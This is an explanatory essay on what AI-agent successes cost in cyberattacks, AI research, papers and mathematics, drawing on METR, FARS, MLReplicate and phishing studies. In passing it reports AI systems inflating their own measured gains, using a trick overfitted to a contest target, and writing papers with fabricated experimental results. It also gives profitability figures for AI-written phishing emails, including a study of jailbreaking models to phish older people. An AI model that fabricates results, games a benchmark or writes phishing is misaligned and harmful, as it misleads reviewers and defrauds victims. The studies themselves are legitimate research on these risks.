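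People arguing about risk often add that whatever one rich organisation can do today, everyone will soon be able to do cheaply. How soon depends on how fast prices fall. A hundredfold fall in the price of the OpenBSD search, to $200, would take two years at 10-fold a year and nearly three at 5-fold. It would take 16 months at 31-fold a year and almost nine years at 1.7-fold, the rates that Gundlach and colleagues found for different bands of scores.

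That delay helps defenders more when they can make repairs quickly. If a program's maintainers repair a flaw within a month, a price falling 10-fold a year drops by only about 17% in that time, which adds almost nothing to the danger. If a hospital needs two years to replace an old system, the price can fall 100-fold before it finishes. The delay gives no protection against an attacker who can afford the initial price, or once someone publishes a working exploit, which others can copy for free. Even after a repair, attackers can use the cheaper search to look for flaws in other programs.

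Extrapolating the price of a fixed level of performance is reasonable when an agent already does the task reliably, the standard for success will stay the same, and tokens make up most of the cost. Scanning old, unmaintained software for a known kind of flaw nearly meets these conditions. Even then, the data of Gundlach and colleagues cover only 19 months, so a forecast for one year is much better supported than one for five, and it should use a range of at least 5-fold to 10-fold a year.

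In other cases the forecast should start from the total cost and project each part separately. Review time and the cost of running experiments on hardware won't fall as fast as token prices. The standard for success may also rise. Defenders can use new models to find and repair the easier flaws, which leaves attackers with harder ones, and a laboratory competing for new results can't rely on what last year's best model could do. Attackers and laboratories may both need performance near the frontier, where Gundlach and colleagues found costs rising.

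## Comparing costs in scientific and AI research

Dividing the cost of an attempt by the success rate only makes sense if each attempt clearly succeeds or fails, but research results vary in quality. A new training method may save 0.2% of the training time or 20%, and a paper may be worthless, sound or important. The experiments may also cost far more than the tokens, and it may take a long time to find out whether an attempt succeeded. METR points out that some changes to how companies train their largest models can't be judged accurately until the companies have spent millions of dollars on training.

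### Curves of score against spending

When results vary in quality, we can plot the score reached against the money spent, including the cost of experiments, with one curve for an agent and another for people. Suppose a person can speed up a program by 1% for every $100 spent. An agent reaches a 2% speedup after spending $40 and 3% after $150, then finds no further improvements.

| Spending | Agent's speedup | Person's speedup |
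|---|---|---|
| $40 | 2% | 0.4% |
| $150 | 3% | 1.5% |
| $300 | 3% | 3% |
| $600 | 3% | 6% |

METR defines several ways to reduce two such curves to a single number, and three of them are useful here:

- Relative cost at a fixed score is the human-relative cost mentioned earlier. A 2% speedup costs $200 from the person and $40 from the agent, a fivefold advantage. At 3% the advantage is only twofold, and the agent can't reach 4% at all.
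- Cost saving is the largest amount a buyer can save by using the agent. Here it is $160, at a speedup of 2%. The agent's third percentage point costs $110, so the buyer should stop the agent at 2% and pay a person $100 for the next one.
- The expenditure horizon, the budget at which the person catches up, is $300.

A buyer cannot keep gaining 2% by running the agent again for another $40. METR explains why by comparing research to picking apples. An agent quickly picks the apples it can reach, so a second run finds none left within reach. People are slower but can reach higher. Agents will therefore look worse on a problem that other agents have already worked on. The horizon also stops being useful once agents beat people at every budget, because the curves then never cross.

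### What people spend on a 1% speedup

In July 2026, METR measured expenditure horizons on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight high-end chips. Contestants build on one another's code. Between May 2024 and April 2026, they set 82 records and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. The contest is easier to measure than most AI research because progress has been fairly steady and testing a change is cheap.

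Nobody had recorded how long the contestants worked, so METR estimated it in two ways. It asked two prolific contributors about six of their records, and they recalled spending 142 hours on changes that together gave a 9.8% speedup, or roughly 14 hours per 1%. It also had a language model estimate the effort behind each record from the code and discussion, which gave 10 hours per 1%. On the six records, the contributors' total was 1.58 times the model's, and multiplying the model's 10 hours by 1.58 gives about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, which METR considers reasonable for a junior AI researcher, that comes to $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

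The estimate is very rough. The 95% confidence interval for the scaling factor runs from 1.07 to 2.62, and that uncertainty alone means a 1% speedup could cost from $1,600 to $3,900. The cost varies more between individual records. One took 5 hours and gave a 1.3% speedup, or about $580 per 1%, while another took 16 hours and gave 0.3%, or $8,000 per 1%.

METR thinks it has probably underestimated the human effort. One contributor reported spending about 500 more hours over the year thinking and talking about ideas. Spread over that person's 18 records, this adds about 28 hours to each, more than the average of 24 hours that the two contributors reported for the six records. Three of the six also drew on other people's published research. By the language model's estimates, a change that copied a known technique took about two hours per 1%, and an original one took about eight times as long.

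### What agents achieved with up to $10,000

METR then gave six models the contest's code as it stood in March 2026, when training took about 86 seconds. Each model worked alone for up to five days and could spend up to $10,000 on tokens and experiments. In most runs, experiments accounted for 70% to 90% of the spending, so free tokens would have cut the total cost by only 10% to 30%.

The two human contributors divided their spending very differently, with roughly $300 of computing and about $3,600 of labour per record. Each used $3,000 to $4,000 worth of computing, across 25 records in total. "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute," one of them told METR. METR suspects that its setup led the agents to waste computing, since they had 32 chips available at all times.

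The agents' own measurements exaggerated their progress. Training times vary slightly from run to run, so an agent that tries hundreds of variants and keeps the fastest will keep some that were just lucky. When METR re-ran the promising solutions at least 40 times, the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared, which left both with horizons of $0. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a final speedup of about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 reached about 1%. At METR's estimate of the human rate, $10,000 spent on people would have produced a 4% speedup.

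Some of the surviving gains were also of little use. The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 70% of the two models' ideas, but those ideas provided only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. One good idea was GPT-5.5's overhaul of how the program loads its data. One that the maintainer rejected was to stop training part of the network just before the network reached the target, a trick too closely fitted to that target. If only acceptable changes count, the speedups fall to about 0.9% for Opus 4.8 and 0.5% for GPT-5.5. People would produce those speedups for $2,250 and $1,250, so the models' horizons could be no higher than those respective amounts.

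METR also calculated the horizons under other assumptions about the human cost, without adjusting for what the maintainer would accept. Dividing each horizon by the assumed human cost of a 1% speedup gives the speedup at which people catch up with the AI agent.

| Assumed human cost of 1% | Opus 4.8 horizon | Speedup there | GPT-5.5 horizon | Speedup there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | 0.12% | $160 | 0.16% |
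| $2,500 | $3,300 | 1.3% | $2,300 | 0.9% |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | 1.4% | $9,400 | 0.9% |

A tenfold change in the assumed human cost changes Opus 4.8's horizon by a factor of 120, and the choice of wage alone could account for much of that. At $60 an hour, the rate Lin and colleagues assumed for penetration testers, 16 hours of work would cost $960, and the horizon would be about $120 instead of $3,300.

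The speedups in the lower two rows are much more stable because the agent has by then found nearly everything it will find. The horizon is therefore roughly its best result multiplied by what people would charge for it. The $14,400 figure exceeds the run's $10,000 budget, so it rests on the assumption that the agent would not improve on its best result so far.

METR argues that a more efficient setup would not change the horizons dramatically. That seems right at rates of $2,500 and above, but not at $1,000. Opus 4.8 had reached a 1.3% speedup by the time it had spent $3,300. If getting there had cost a third as much, its horizon at the $1,000 rate would have been at least $1,300 instead of $120. When human labour is cheap, the cost of an agent's experiments can determine whether the agent is worth using.

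METR doesn't appear to have published horizons for later models such as Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, so these results may understate what agents can now do. Testing newer models on this contest is getting harder. In earlier runs that started from a 2024 record, Opus 4.7 remembered later records and set out to apply "known speedrun improvements". Starting from a newer record avoids this, but recent records already include work by agents. METR's comparison also leaves out people working with agents, who might do better than people or agents alone.

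### Papers for a few dollars

The NanoGPT contest measures progress by time. Research papers have no comparable score, so the cost of a successful paper depends on who judges it.

The best-known claim of this kind is about The AI Scientist, a system that Sakana AI released in 2024. It comes up with an idea, runs experiments and writes a paper. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), a later account of the system, puts the cost of the original version at about $10 to $15 per paper. That version started from a template of code that people had prepared for the experiments, and an automated reviewer scored the results.

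*Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025), an independent test, found a similar cost of $6 to $15 per paper, but also counted human time. Its researchers spent 15 hours preparing a template and about 10 hours thinking up initial ideas, reviewing outputs and refining results. That came to about 3.5 hours per paper, not counting the 5 hours spent on installation. They estimated that an undergraduate would need 20 to 40 hours for a similar paper and an experienced researcher 10 to 20.

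If everyone's time costs $100 an hour, the human time adds $350 to each AI paper. This reduces the cost advantage from 67–667-fold to about 3–11-fold. The evaluators thought the papers were relatively poor and that an experienced researcher would be reluctant to write anything of that quality.

Newer systems have lower advertised prices. *OmniScientist* (2026) lists $2.63 per paper with Claude Sonnet 5, $4.34 with GPT-5.6, and 3 to 6 cents with open models that its developers ran on their own machines. A judge panel scored the papers. These prices can be compared with the cost of a researcher's paper only if the panel's standards match those of the people who would use the research.

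In *MLReplicate*, Gaddipati, Muhammed and colleagues (2026) tested how well automated judgments agree with human ones. They gave six systems the hypotheses and experimental designs from eight award-winning machine-learning papers. The systems produced 45 manuscripts, of which eight were too short to review. Automated reviewers accepted 10 of the remaining 37, and human experts then reviewed those 10. The experts' average rating for every system fell between borderline reject and reject, and their overall ratings correlated only weakly with those of the automated reviewers.

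| System | Cost per paper | Human reviews that found fabricated or unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|
| CycleResearcher | $0.46 | 33% |
| Agent Laboratory | $0.92 | 59% |
| Tiny Scientist | $1.09 | 67% |
| AI Researcher | $17.72 | 100% |

AI Researcher's figure comes from a single paper, so the table doesn't show that spending more leads to more fabrication. CycleResearcher, in the first row, only writes text and runs no experiments, so any experimental results it reports are invented. Yet the experts reported fabricated or unsupported claims in only a third of their reviews, and they rated it slightly higher than the other systems. A system can evidently save money by skipping the research, and reviewers who see only the paper may not notice.

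The automated reviewers accepted five of Agent Laboratory's eight papers, at a cost of about $1.50 per accepted paper. They accepted no papers from the second version of The AI Scientist (2025). The experts didn't consider any system's output reliably publishable, so we can't calculate a cost per accepted paper by their standard. All six systems used models that are now old, and newer models would probably do better.

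Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026) give the fullest accounting, in *FARS*. Their system produced 166 papers on AI in 417 hours and cost about $186,000, including computing for experiments. That is about $1,120 per paper, hundreds of times OmniScientist's price. They kept the weak papers and the negative results, and recruited volunteers who reviewed 140 of the papers with access to the code and experiment logs.

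Sixteen papers reached an average score of 6 out of 10, the acceptance threshold on the scale of a leading conference. That makes the cost per acceptable paper about $9,800 (140 × $1,120 / 16). But 14 of the 16 had only one reviewer. Among the 95 papers with two or three reviewers, only two reached the threshold, which gives about $53,000 per acceptable paper. This second figure may be too high, because no reviewer gave any paper more than 6, so a paper with several reviews could average 6 only if every reviewer gave it a 6.

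At $150 an hour, $9,800 pays for 65 hours of a researcher's work and $53,000 pays for about 355. An agent is cheaper if a researcher would need more hours than that to produce an equally good paper, including time spent on papers that fall short. Tang and colleagues didn't measure how long a researcher would need. They also didn't pay for the 282 reviews. At three hours each and $100 an hour, the reviews would have added about $85,000, nearly half the cost of producing the papers. The reviewers had to check for fabrication as well as quality, and they flagged integrity problems in 39 of the 140 papers.

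### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematical proofs need much less of this reviewing when an agent writes them in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. The checker can confirm that a proof is correct, but not that the theorem is interesting. Figures for cost per success are therefore much more reliable for these proofs than for papers.

*h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) measures how many problems a model solves as its budget rises, and includes failures in the average cost. On PutnamBench, a set of 672 university competition problems, its simple agent solved 598 at an average of $1.08 per problem, or about $1.21 per solution. A more elaborate system using the same model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, solved 597 at an estimated $1.47 per problem, or about $1.65 per solution. The success rates are practically the same, so a table listing only accuracy would hide the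 difference in cost. Of the 12 earlier research benchmarks that Gaddipati and colleagues compared with their own, only three report cost.

On harder problems, each further success can cost much more. Moalla and colleagues also tested an agent on 100 research conjectures that mathematicians had already settled. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the agent solved 66 with a spending limit of $25 per conjecture and 73 with a limit of $150. If every failure used its full budget, the first 66 solutions cost between $13 and $38 each, and the next seven between about $480 and $610. With a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent solved 66 with a limit of less than $9. For these problems, switching to a better model was a far cheaper way to improve than raising the old model's budget.

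*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) gives an unusually complete set of costs for AI attempts at unsolved problems. It covers 68 open conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, selected because solving them would merit a paper in a leading journal. Five models had one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra settled two, and the other models settled none. Astra's attempts cost roughly $20,000 in total, or about $10,000 per conjecture settled.

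Further attempts with Astra, many with larger budgets, settled three more conjectures and brought the total cost to over $220,000. Those three cost about $67,000 each. As with the tasks described earlier, the conjectures varied in difficulty. Astra settled one in all six attempts, at an average of $159, and another in all four, at an average of $211, but it failed in all 172 completed attempts at 56 others. Somebody who wants any publishable result could reasonably expect to pay $10,000 for the first ones, but nobody can estimate the cost of settling a particular one of those 56.

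A less complete account can make such results look much cheaper. Aarhus University describes how Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus settled nine of 353 Erdős problems at a typical cost of "a few hundred dollars per problem". If each of the 353 cost $300 to attempt, the cost per success was about $11,800. Adamczewski and Bloom found that the nine solutions unambiguously resolved only four of the original problems, which would raise the cost to about $26,500 per resolved problem.

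It isn't clear what this work would cost if people did it. At $150 an hour, $10,000 buys about 67 hours of a mathematician's time. Most of the 68 conjectures had remained unsettled despite a lot of attention over several decades, so a mathematician would be unlikely to succeed with 67 more hours. One of them dates from 1931, and Astra disproved it twice, for $405 and $1,384. But people hadn't worked on these problems continuously, and nobody knows how many hours they had spent. The $10,000 also doesn't include the time mathematicians still need to work through the new proofs and understand the ideas in them.

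### A $100,000 attack on HAWK

The most expensive success with a published price is an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method meant to resist quantum computers. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how one researcher and a team of agents running Claude Mythos Preview found a way to halve HAWK's effective key size. Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 in model use. If the researcher worked all 60 hours at $100 an hour, their time added only $6,000.

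That is the cost of a successful search. Anthropic has since looked for weaknesses in other cryptographic methods and found some, several of them minor, but hasn't said what those searches cost. If each search cost $100,000 and one in three produced a result as important as the HAWK attack, the cost per success would be $300,000.

Checking was fairly easy because the attack can be run in full to see whether it works. For about the same $100,000, Mythos also improved an attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used encryption standard, but this attack is far too slow to run, so people had to check the reasoning. Anthropic's researchers, who weren't cryptographers, spent several hundred hours learning the subject, validating the result and writing the paper. At $100 an hour, 300 hours would add $30,000. Mythos found the improvement in a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to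 become confident that it was correct.

People may have been able to find the attack on HAWK at a reasonable price, even though HAWK had survived two years of expert review. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), Leo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, said that three or four earlier attacks had come very close. Daan van Gent, who had worked on one of them, thought only a modest step had been missing. A human researcher reached similar results later the same week. The blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) points out that the attack extended well-known tools and needed no fundamentally new mathematics.

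Two years is therefore a poor measure of the human cost, because it is how long HAWK was open to review. Nobody has published how many hours experts spent attacking it. Much of their work also went into the earlier results that Mythos built on, just as some NanoGPT contestants saved time by using published ideas. A fair comparison would start both sides from the same literature and compare the cost of the final step. At $100 an hour, the cost of the agents and the researcher's time would pay for 1,060 hours of expert work. An expert as close to finding the attack as van Gent might have needed far fewer. The person who found it that week doesn't show how many hours an expert would need, because the article leaves out how long they worked and whether they already knew that an attack existed.

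However, the experts who were close to the result hadn't reached it, and Anthropic's researcher had no expertise in this branch of cryptography. An organisation without such an expert would have to find one, persuade them to work on HAWK and pay them whether or not they succeeded. For that organisation, $106,000 could be a good price even if the right expert could have done the work in a month.

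## From a cheaper task to more attacks or faster research

A criminal who paid $106,000 for the attack on HAWK could not have stolen anything with it, because HAWK was only a proposed standard. A cheap result leads to more harm or faster progress only if its cost was what limited them. That is premise 7, and we can't test it by comparing an agent's price with a person's, however carefully we count the failures, reviews and wages.

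### How much a cheaper task saves

Suppose one task makes up a share s of the total cost of an attack or a research project. If the task becomes k times cheaper and everything else costs the same, then

new total / old total = 1 − s + s/k

If the task makes up 20% of the total cost (s = 20%) and its price falls tenfold (k = 10), the total falls by only 18%. Even if the task were free, the total would fall by only 20%. In the running example, a correct result costs $40 from the agent and $100 from the person, so k is 2.5 and the saving is 12%.

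The formula also works for time. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) quotes Google DeepMind's announcement that AlphaEvolve, an AI system that searches for better algorithms, made one operation in Gemini's architecture 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. By the formula, that operation took up about 5% of the training time, so making it instant would have saved no more than about 5%.

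A small saving per attack can still greatly increase the number of attacks. A group that spends $100,000 a year can make 100 attacks at $1,000 each, or about 122 at $820 each. The lower cost also makes it worthwhile to attack targets worth between $820 and $1,000 to an attacker. The number of attacks could multiply if there are thousands of these targets, but will barely change if there are only a few.

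A task can also account for a larger share of an attack's time than of its cost. Suppose it accounts for 20% of the cost but eight of the ten days that the group needs. If an agent does the task in a tenth of the time, the attack takes 2.8 days, and the same people can carry out 3.6 times as many attacks. An agent that works on many targets in parallel could increase the number of attacks further.

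The formula also requires an old total cost to compare with the new one. A group that couldn't find an expert at any price had no old total, and the expert's task may have been its only obstacle, even if that task would have been 20% of the cost.

### Which stages of an attack cost the most

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) estimated the shares that the formula needs. They argue that the main cyber risk from AI is a "cost collapse" in stages of an attack that used to require a lot of time or expertise. Their framework identifies the expensive stages of typical attacks, tests how much a model helps with each, and combines the results into a score for how much cheaper the attacks become. They compare their set of attacks to the basket of goods that statisticians use to measure inflation.

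To find the expensive stages, the team asked ten security experts at Google what it would take to repeat thirteen well-known attacks without AI. The experts estimated the days of work for each stage, and the team priced those days at a salary of $500,000 a year. The last column below applies the share formula.

| Stage | Average share of cost | Attacks where it was at least 10% | Saving if ten times cheaper |
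|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing tools ("weaponization") | 35.9% | 9 of 13 | 32% |
| Gathering information | 19.2% | 7 | 17% |
| Acting on the attack's goal | 17.6% | 5 | 16% |
| Exploiting a weakness | 9.8% | 4 | 9% |
| Delivery | 8.3% | 4 | 7% |
| Remote control | 6.4% | 3 | 6% |
| Installation | 3.2% | 2 | 3% |

No single stage is expensive enough that making it cheaper with AI would cause the total cost of an attack to collapse. Even if the two most expensive stages both became ten times cheaper, an average attack would still cost half as much as before. Each stage's share of the cost also varies widely between attacks. Preparing tools took less than 10% of the cost in four of the thirteen attacks, so even free tools would save little in those cases. Including one espionage operation, SolarWinds, raises the average share of the goal stage from 11% to 17.6%.

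These are the costs of repeating attacks that had already worked, so they leave out failed campaigns, much as the $50 figure for the OpenBSD flaw left out the other runs. The thirteen cases are also mostly major espionage, sabotage and data theft. An ordinary criminal also has to turn access into money, which may be the hardest part.

### Why most possible attacks never happen

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, studied these other costs before language models existed. In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, he starts from the condition that an attack made for money must bring in more on average than it costs. The average has to include attacks that fail, and the cost has to include finding victims and collecting the money. Many technically easy attacks don't meet this condition. Florêncio and Herley's *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of guessing bank passwords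 from the names of people's dogs. This may occasionally work, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the accounts would bring in.

According to Herley, criminals have preferred attacks whose cost barely rises with the number of victims, such as mass emails. Attacks that need effort for each victim are profitable only when the attacker can pick out the right people. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* adds that these victims' wealth must be visible and very concentrated.

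Suppose one person in 10,000 would be a profitable victim, and the attacker needs one attack in 20 to succeed. Herley shows that the attacker needs a sign that is 500 times as common among profitable victims as among everyone else. Few signs are that good: even after decades of medical research, a positive mammogram is only about 14.5 times as common in women with cancer as in women without it.

Agents can greatly relax this requirement. If a success brings in $1,000 and each attempt costs $50, the attacker needs one success in 20 to break even. If an agent lowers the cost to $1, one in 1,000 is enough, and the sign has to be only ten times more common among profitable victims than among others, so a sign as informative as a mammogram would be enough.

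But an agent helps much less with collecting the money. Banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud, so thieves need "money mules", people who receive a stolen payment and send it on in a form that nobody can reverse. Herley reports that each mule is good for only one or two uses, and that recruiting mules limits the business of stealing bank passwords. A group that recruits ten mules a month can empty about 20 accounts in that time, whether it has stolen a hundred passwords or a hundred thousand. Making password theft free would not let that group empty any more accounts.

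Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, argue that language models will change both sides of Herley's condition. They write the value of an attack as

value = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of finding and exploiting the flaw

Attackers have mostly ignored rarely used software because an exploit for a program with 10,000 users costs less than one for a program with ten million, but not a thousand times less. If each of the 10,000 users would bring in $1 and the exploit costs $20,000, the attacker loses $10,000. If an agent produces the exploit for $2,000, the attacker makes $8,000 from users whom attackers had previously ignored.

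Models could also raise the profit per victim by searching each person's files for whatever is most valuable. To test this, the team had models search about half a million emails from 150 employees of the bankrupt energy company Enron. The models found about twice as many passwords as a conventional tool, but the search cost $60 to $100 instead of $1.50. The team calculated that a model was worth using if each password was worth more than 40 cents, assuming that removing false positives cost nothing.

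Both arguments depend on whether an attack on a small victim brings in more than it costs. Herley considers most passwords other than bank passwords worthless, and reports that criminals could buy access to infected computers for 10 to 18 cents each. The search of the Enron emails cost 40 to 67 cents per person, more than access to a whole computer cost on that market. The search would still be profitable if one person in a thousand could be made to pay $1,000, an average of $1 per person. The argument of Carlini, Nasr and colleagues is therefore plausible for small victims, but it depends on how many of them would pay, which their experiments didn't measure.

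### The profit on a phishing email

The most complete accounts are for phishing emails, which trick people into clicking a link or giving away information. An early paper, *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), assumed that emails based on automated research about each victim would succeed 66% of the time. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) then tested such emails on 101 volunteers, mostly at universities, who didn't know the study was about phishing.

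The team assumed that a successful fraud brings in $136, an industry estimate. They also assumed that 2.35% of clicks lead to a successful fraud, which is the median rate at which clicks on ordinary marketing lead to sales. The table uses these assumptions and an average Russian wage of $5.47 an hour.

| Email | Clicked | Human minutes | Income per email | Cost per email | Profit per email |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
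| Generic scam | 11.5% | 15 | $0.37 | $1.38 | −$1.01 |
| Human expert | 54.2% | 30 | $1.73 | $2.75 | −$1.01 |
| AI with human checks | 56.0% | 4.4 | $1.79 | $0.45 | $1.34 |
| AI alone | 53.8% | 1 | $1.72 | $0.14 | $1.58 |

AI made the emails profitable by replacing human time, since its click rate was no better than the expert's. Human time was almost the entire cost of the expert's email, so s in the share formula is close to 100%, and the saving on that task carries over almost fully to the total. Having a person check the AI's emails cost more than it earned. (Each group had only about 25 people, so the small differences between the click rates of the last three groups mean nothing.)

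The team also counted 260 hours for building the software, worth about $16,000. At $1.58 an email, an attacker recovers that cost after about 10,000 emails.

Most of the uncertainty is about income. At the lowest and highest conversion rates that Heiding and colleagues considered, 0.6% and 7.9%, the AI email brings in between 44 cents and $5.78. The payoff per victim is just as uncertain. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) cites FBI figures that work out at about $33,000 per reported victim among Americans aged 60 and over, though frauds of that size usually take much more than one email. Heiding and colleagues also left out the time it takes to turn a click into money, and acknowledged that their profit estimates are probably too high.

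Click rates can also be much lower. In Heiding and Lermen's own test, 108 older volunteers received 268 AI-written emails and clicked on 12 of them, or 4.5%. At that rate, with the other assumptions unchanged, an email brings in 14.3 cents and costs 14.1 cents, leaving almost no profit. Without the minute of human time, the profit would be about 9 cents per email, and the attacker would need to send about 173,000 emails to recover the cost of the software. The two tests aren't directly comparable, because the later emails were less personal and the volunteers knew they were in a study of emails. Still, the results suggest that the profitability of AI phishing depends more on how people respond than on the cost of each email, which is already close to zero.

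### What defenders save, and who pays for repairs

Defenders can use the same models. In a test by Heiding and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised 97% of 363 phishing emails. If a filter stopped that share of the AI emails in the table, the average income per email sent would fall from $1.72 to about 5 cents, well below the 14 cents each one costs. The model flagged none of the 18 legitimate emails in the test, but with so few, the true rate of false alarms could be as high as 15%, which would make the filter unusable. Attackers can also try their emails on the same model before sending them.

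Finding flaws in software has become cheaper for defenders too, but they must also confirm each flaw, repair it and release a new version. Suppose a software project spends $100 to find a flaw and $500 on the remaining work. An agent that finds flaws for $40 each lowers the cost per flaw from $600 to $540. If it also finds ten times as many flaws and the project fixes them all, the software becomes safer, but the total cost rises from $600 to $5,400.

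The people who must check and repair reported flaws are often a small team of volunteers. METR found that cURL, an open-source tool for transferring data, disclosed nine flaws in all of 2025 and 36 in less than six months of 2026, 22 of them low-severity. Anthropic is donating up to $100 million in model credits for finding and fixing flaws, but maintainers still have to decide which reports are real and whether a repair is safe. According to *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, a report by the security company VulnCheck (Garrity, 2026), Anthropic listed more than 23,000 findings from one such programme, of which only 126 had led to published entries in the public catalogue of flaws. The difference suggests that finding flaws is no longer the slow part, though it doesn't measure wasted effort, because some findings may not be real or may still be awaiting repair.

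Everyone who uses the software then has to install the repair. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, reports that Microsoft published 1,415 security advisories in October 2026, compared with about 100 a month before June. If an organisation spent one minute on each, it would spend almost 24 hours on that month's advisories instead of less than two. The real increase in work is smaller because Microsoft releases many repairs together. Even so, the Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* concludes that reports are arriving faster than people can check and act on them. In April 2026 the US National Vulnerability Database began giving priority to flaws that attackers were known to be using and to software used by the federal government.

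Defenders do have a large advantage, because a repair protects everybody who installs it and old code contains a limited number of flaws. Researchers at Cisco Talos, the security group whose figures Hinton reports, expect discoveries to peak as models work through the backlog, as happened with an earlier class of flaws after 2005. Until then, attackers can study each published repair to learn which flaw it fixed, so organisations that install updates slowly could be worse off than before.

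### Whether attacks have increased

Lists of flaws known to have been exploited grew much more slowly than the number of flaws disclosed. If the cost of finding flaws had been limiting attacks, a surge in discoveries should have led to a surge in exploited flaws.

| Source | Comparison | Flaws disclosed | Flaws known to be exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talos, in Hinton | With a year earlier | +105% | +37% |
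| Garrity | First half of 2026 with previous six months | +45% | +10% |

Lists of this kind lag behind events, because it can take months or years for someone to exploit a flaw and for someone else to notice. One comparison in Garrity's report avoids most of this problem by counting only flaws exploited within 31 days of publication. There were 196 in the first half of 2024, 194 in the first half of 2025 and roughly 200 in the first half of 2026. Attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws discovered by AI, or 1.3%, about the same share as for flaws in general.

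Google found that exploitation had grown by almost 100%, according to Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*. That fits the cost argument far better than growth of 10% or 37%. The underlying report, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. Each organisation sees different attacks, which may explain part of the gap between the figures. Of 61 exploited flaws that VulnCheck observed on its own test machines, only 12 were on the US government's list, the list Talos used.

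The median time between a flaw's publication and the first evidence that attackers had exploited it fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. This could reflect cheaper exploit development, but the share of flaws exploited on or before the day of publication also fell, from 29% to 23%.

All these lists count distinct flaws rather than attacks, so a flaw used against ten thousand companies instead of ten would still count once. Talos points out that attackers need only enough working flaws to reach their targets, and that more than a third of the flaws in active use date from 2025 or earlier. This suggests that the supply of new flaws wasn't the main limit for most attackers, but it doesn't rule out an increase in the number of victims.

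Attackers may also have lacked access to the cheapest way of finding flaws, since Anthropic restricted Mythos to vetted users. But they are starting to use AI for this work. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes an exploit of a previously unknown flaw, the first such exploit that Google believes an attacker developed with AI. The attacker planned to use it widely, and Google may have prevented that by finding the exploit first. An attack that defenders stop adds no victims, but it is evidence that the cost argument applies to at least one real attacker.

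Fraud is harder to judge because it was already rising. Heiding and colleagues cite FBI figures showing that reported phishing grew from about 115,000 cases in 2019 to 300,000 in 2023, mostly before capable language models were widely available. Reports of costly impersonation scams against older Americans more than quadrupled between 2020 and 2024. To attribute a later increase to AI, one would have to show that fraud grew faster than this trend. Technology has also changed crime before without changing its overall cost much. Schneier, in *The Cost of Cybercrime*, quotes a survey that found the same general picture as in 2012, with tax and welfare fraud costing a typical citizen hundreds of dollars a year and purely computer-based crimes only tens of cents.

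### Whether cheap labour is enough to speed up research

People disagree about how much AI research will speed up when labour becomes cheap but computing doesn't. Some expect rapid progress, because a laboratory could run thousands of agents that think up and program ideas. Others expect these agents to spend most of their time waiting, because testing an idea takes chips and the number of chips stays the same.

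Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of another. Let L be research labour and C computing, both measured relative to today. With equal weight on each, a standard model is

rate of progress = (½ × L^r + ½ × C^r)^(1/r), where r = 1 − 1/elasticity

The table shows how much faster research becomes if labour increases and computing doesn't.

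| Elasticity | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 times faster | 2 times faster |
| 0.8 | 5.3 times faster | 16 times faster |
| 1 | 10 times faster | no limit |

The equal weights are only for illustration. With other weights, computing still eventually sets a ceiling when the elasticity is below 1, and the ceiling depends heavily on the exact elasticity. Past data are a poor guide to the elasticity because AI companies have usually added researchers and chips at the same time.

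The best evidence that experiments will be the limit comes from METR's test on the NanoGPT speedrun, where most of the agents' spending went on experiments, so cheaper labour would have saved little. People in the same contest, by contrast, used about $3,600 of labour and $300 of computing per record. If their labour became ten times cheaper, a record would cost $660 instead of $3,900, a saving of 83%. A second tenfold fall would lower the cost to $336, and a third only to about $304. Both sides of the dispute can therefore be right at different times, because cheaper labour saves a lot at first but very little once computing makes up most of the cost.

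Those who expect faster progress can reasonably reply that labour can reduce the amount of computing experiments need. Researchers can choose their tests more carefully, try ideas on smaller models, or improve the training program itself. Contestants in the speedrun have improved the program so much that the same amount of computing now allows more than 20 times as many training runs as when the contest began. The formula above leaves out this effect because it treats C as fixed. The reply is weaker for ideas that only a very large training run can test, and each further speedup of the program is likely to be harder to find.

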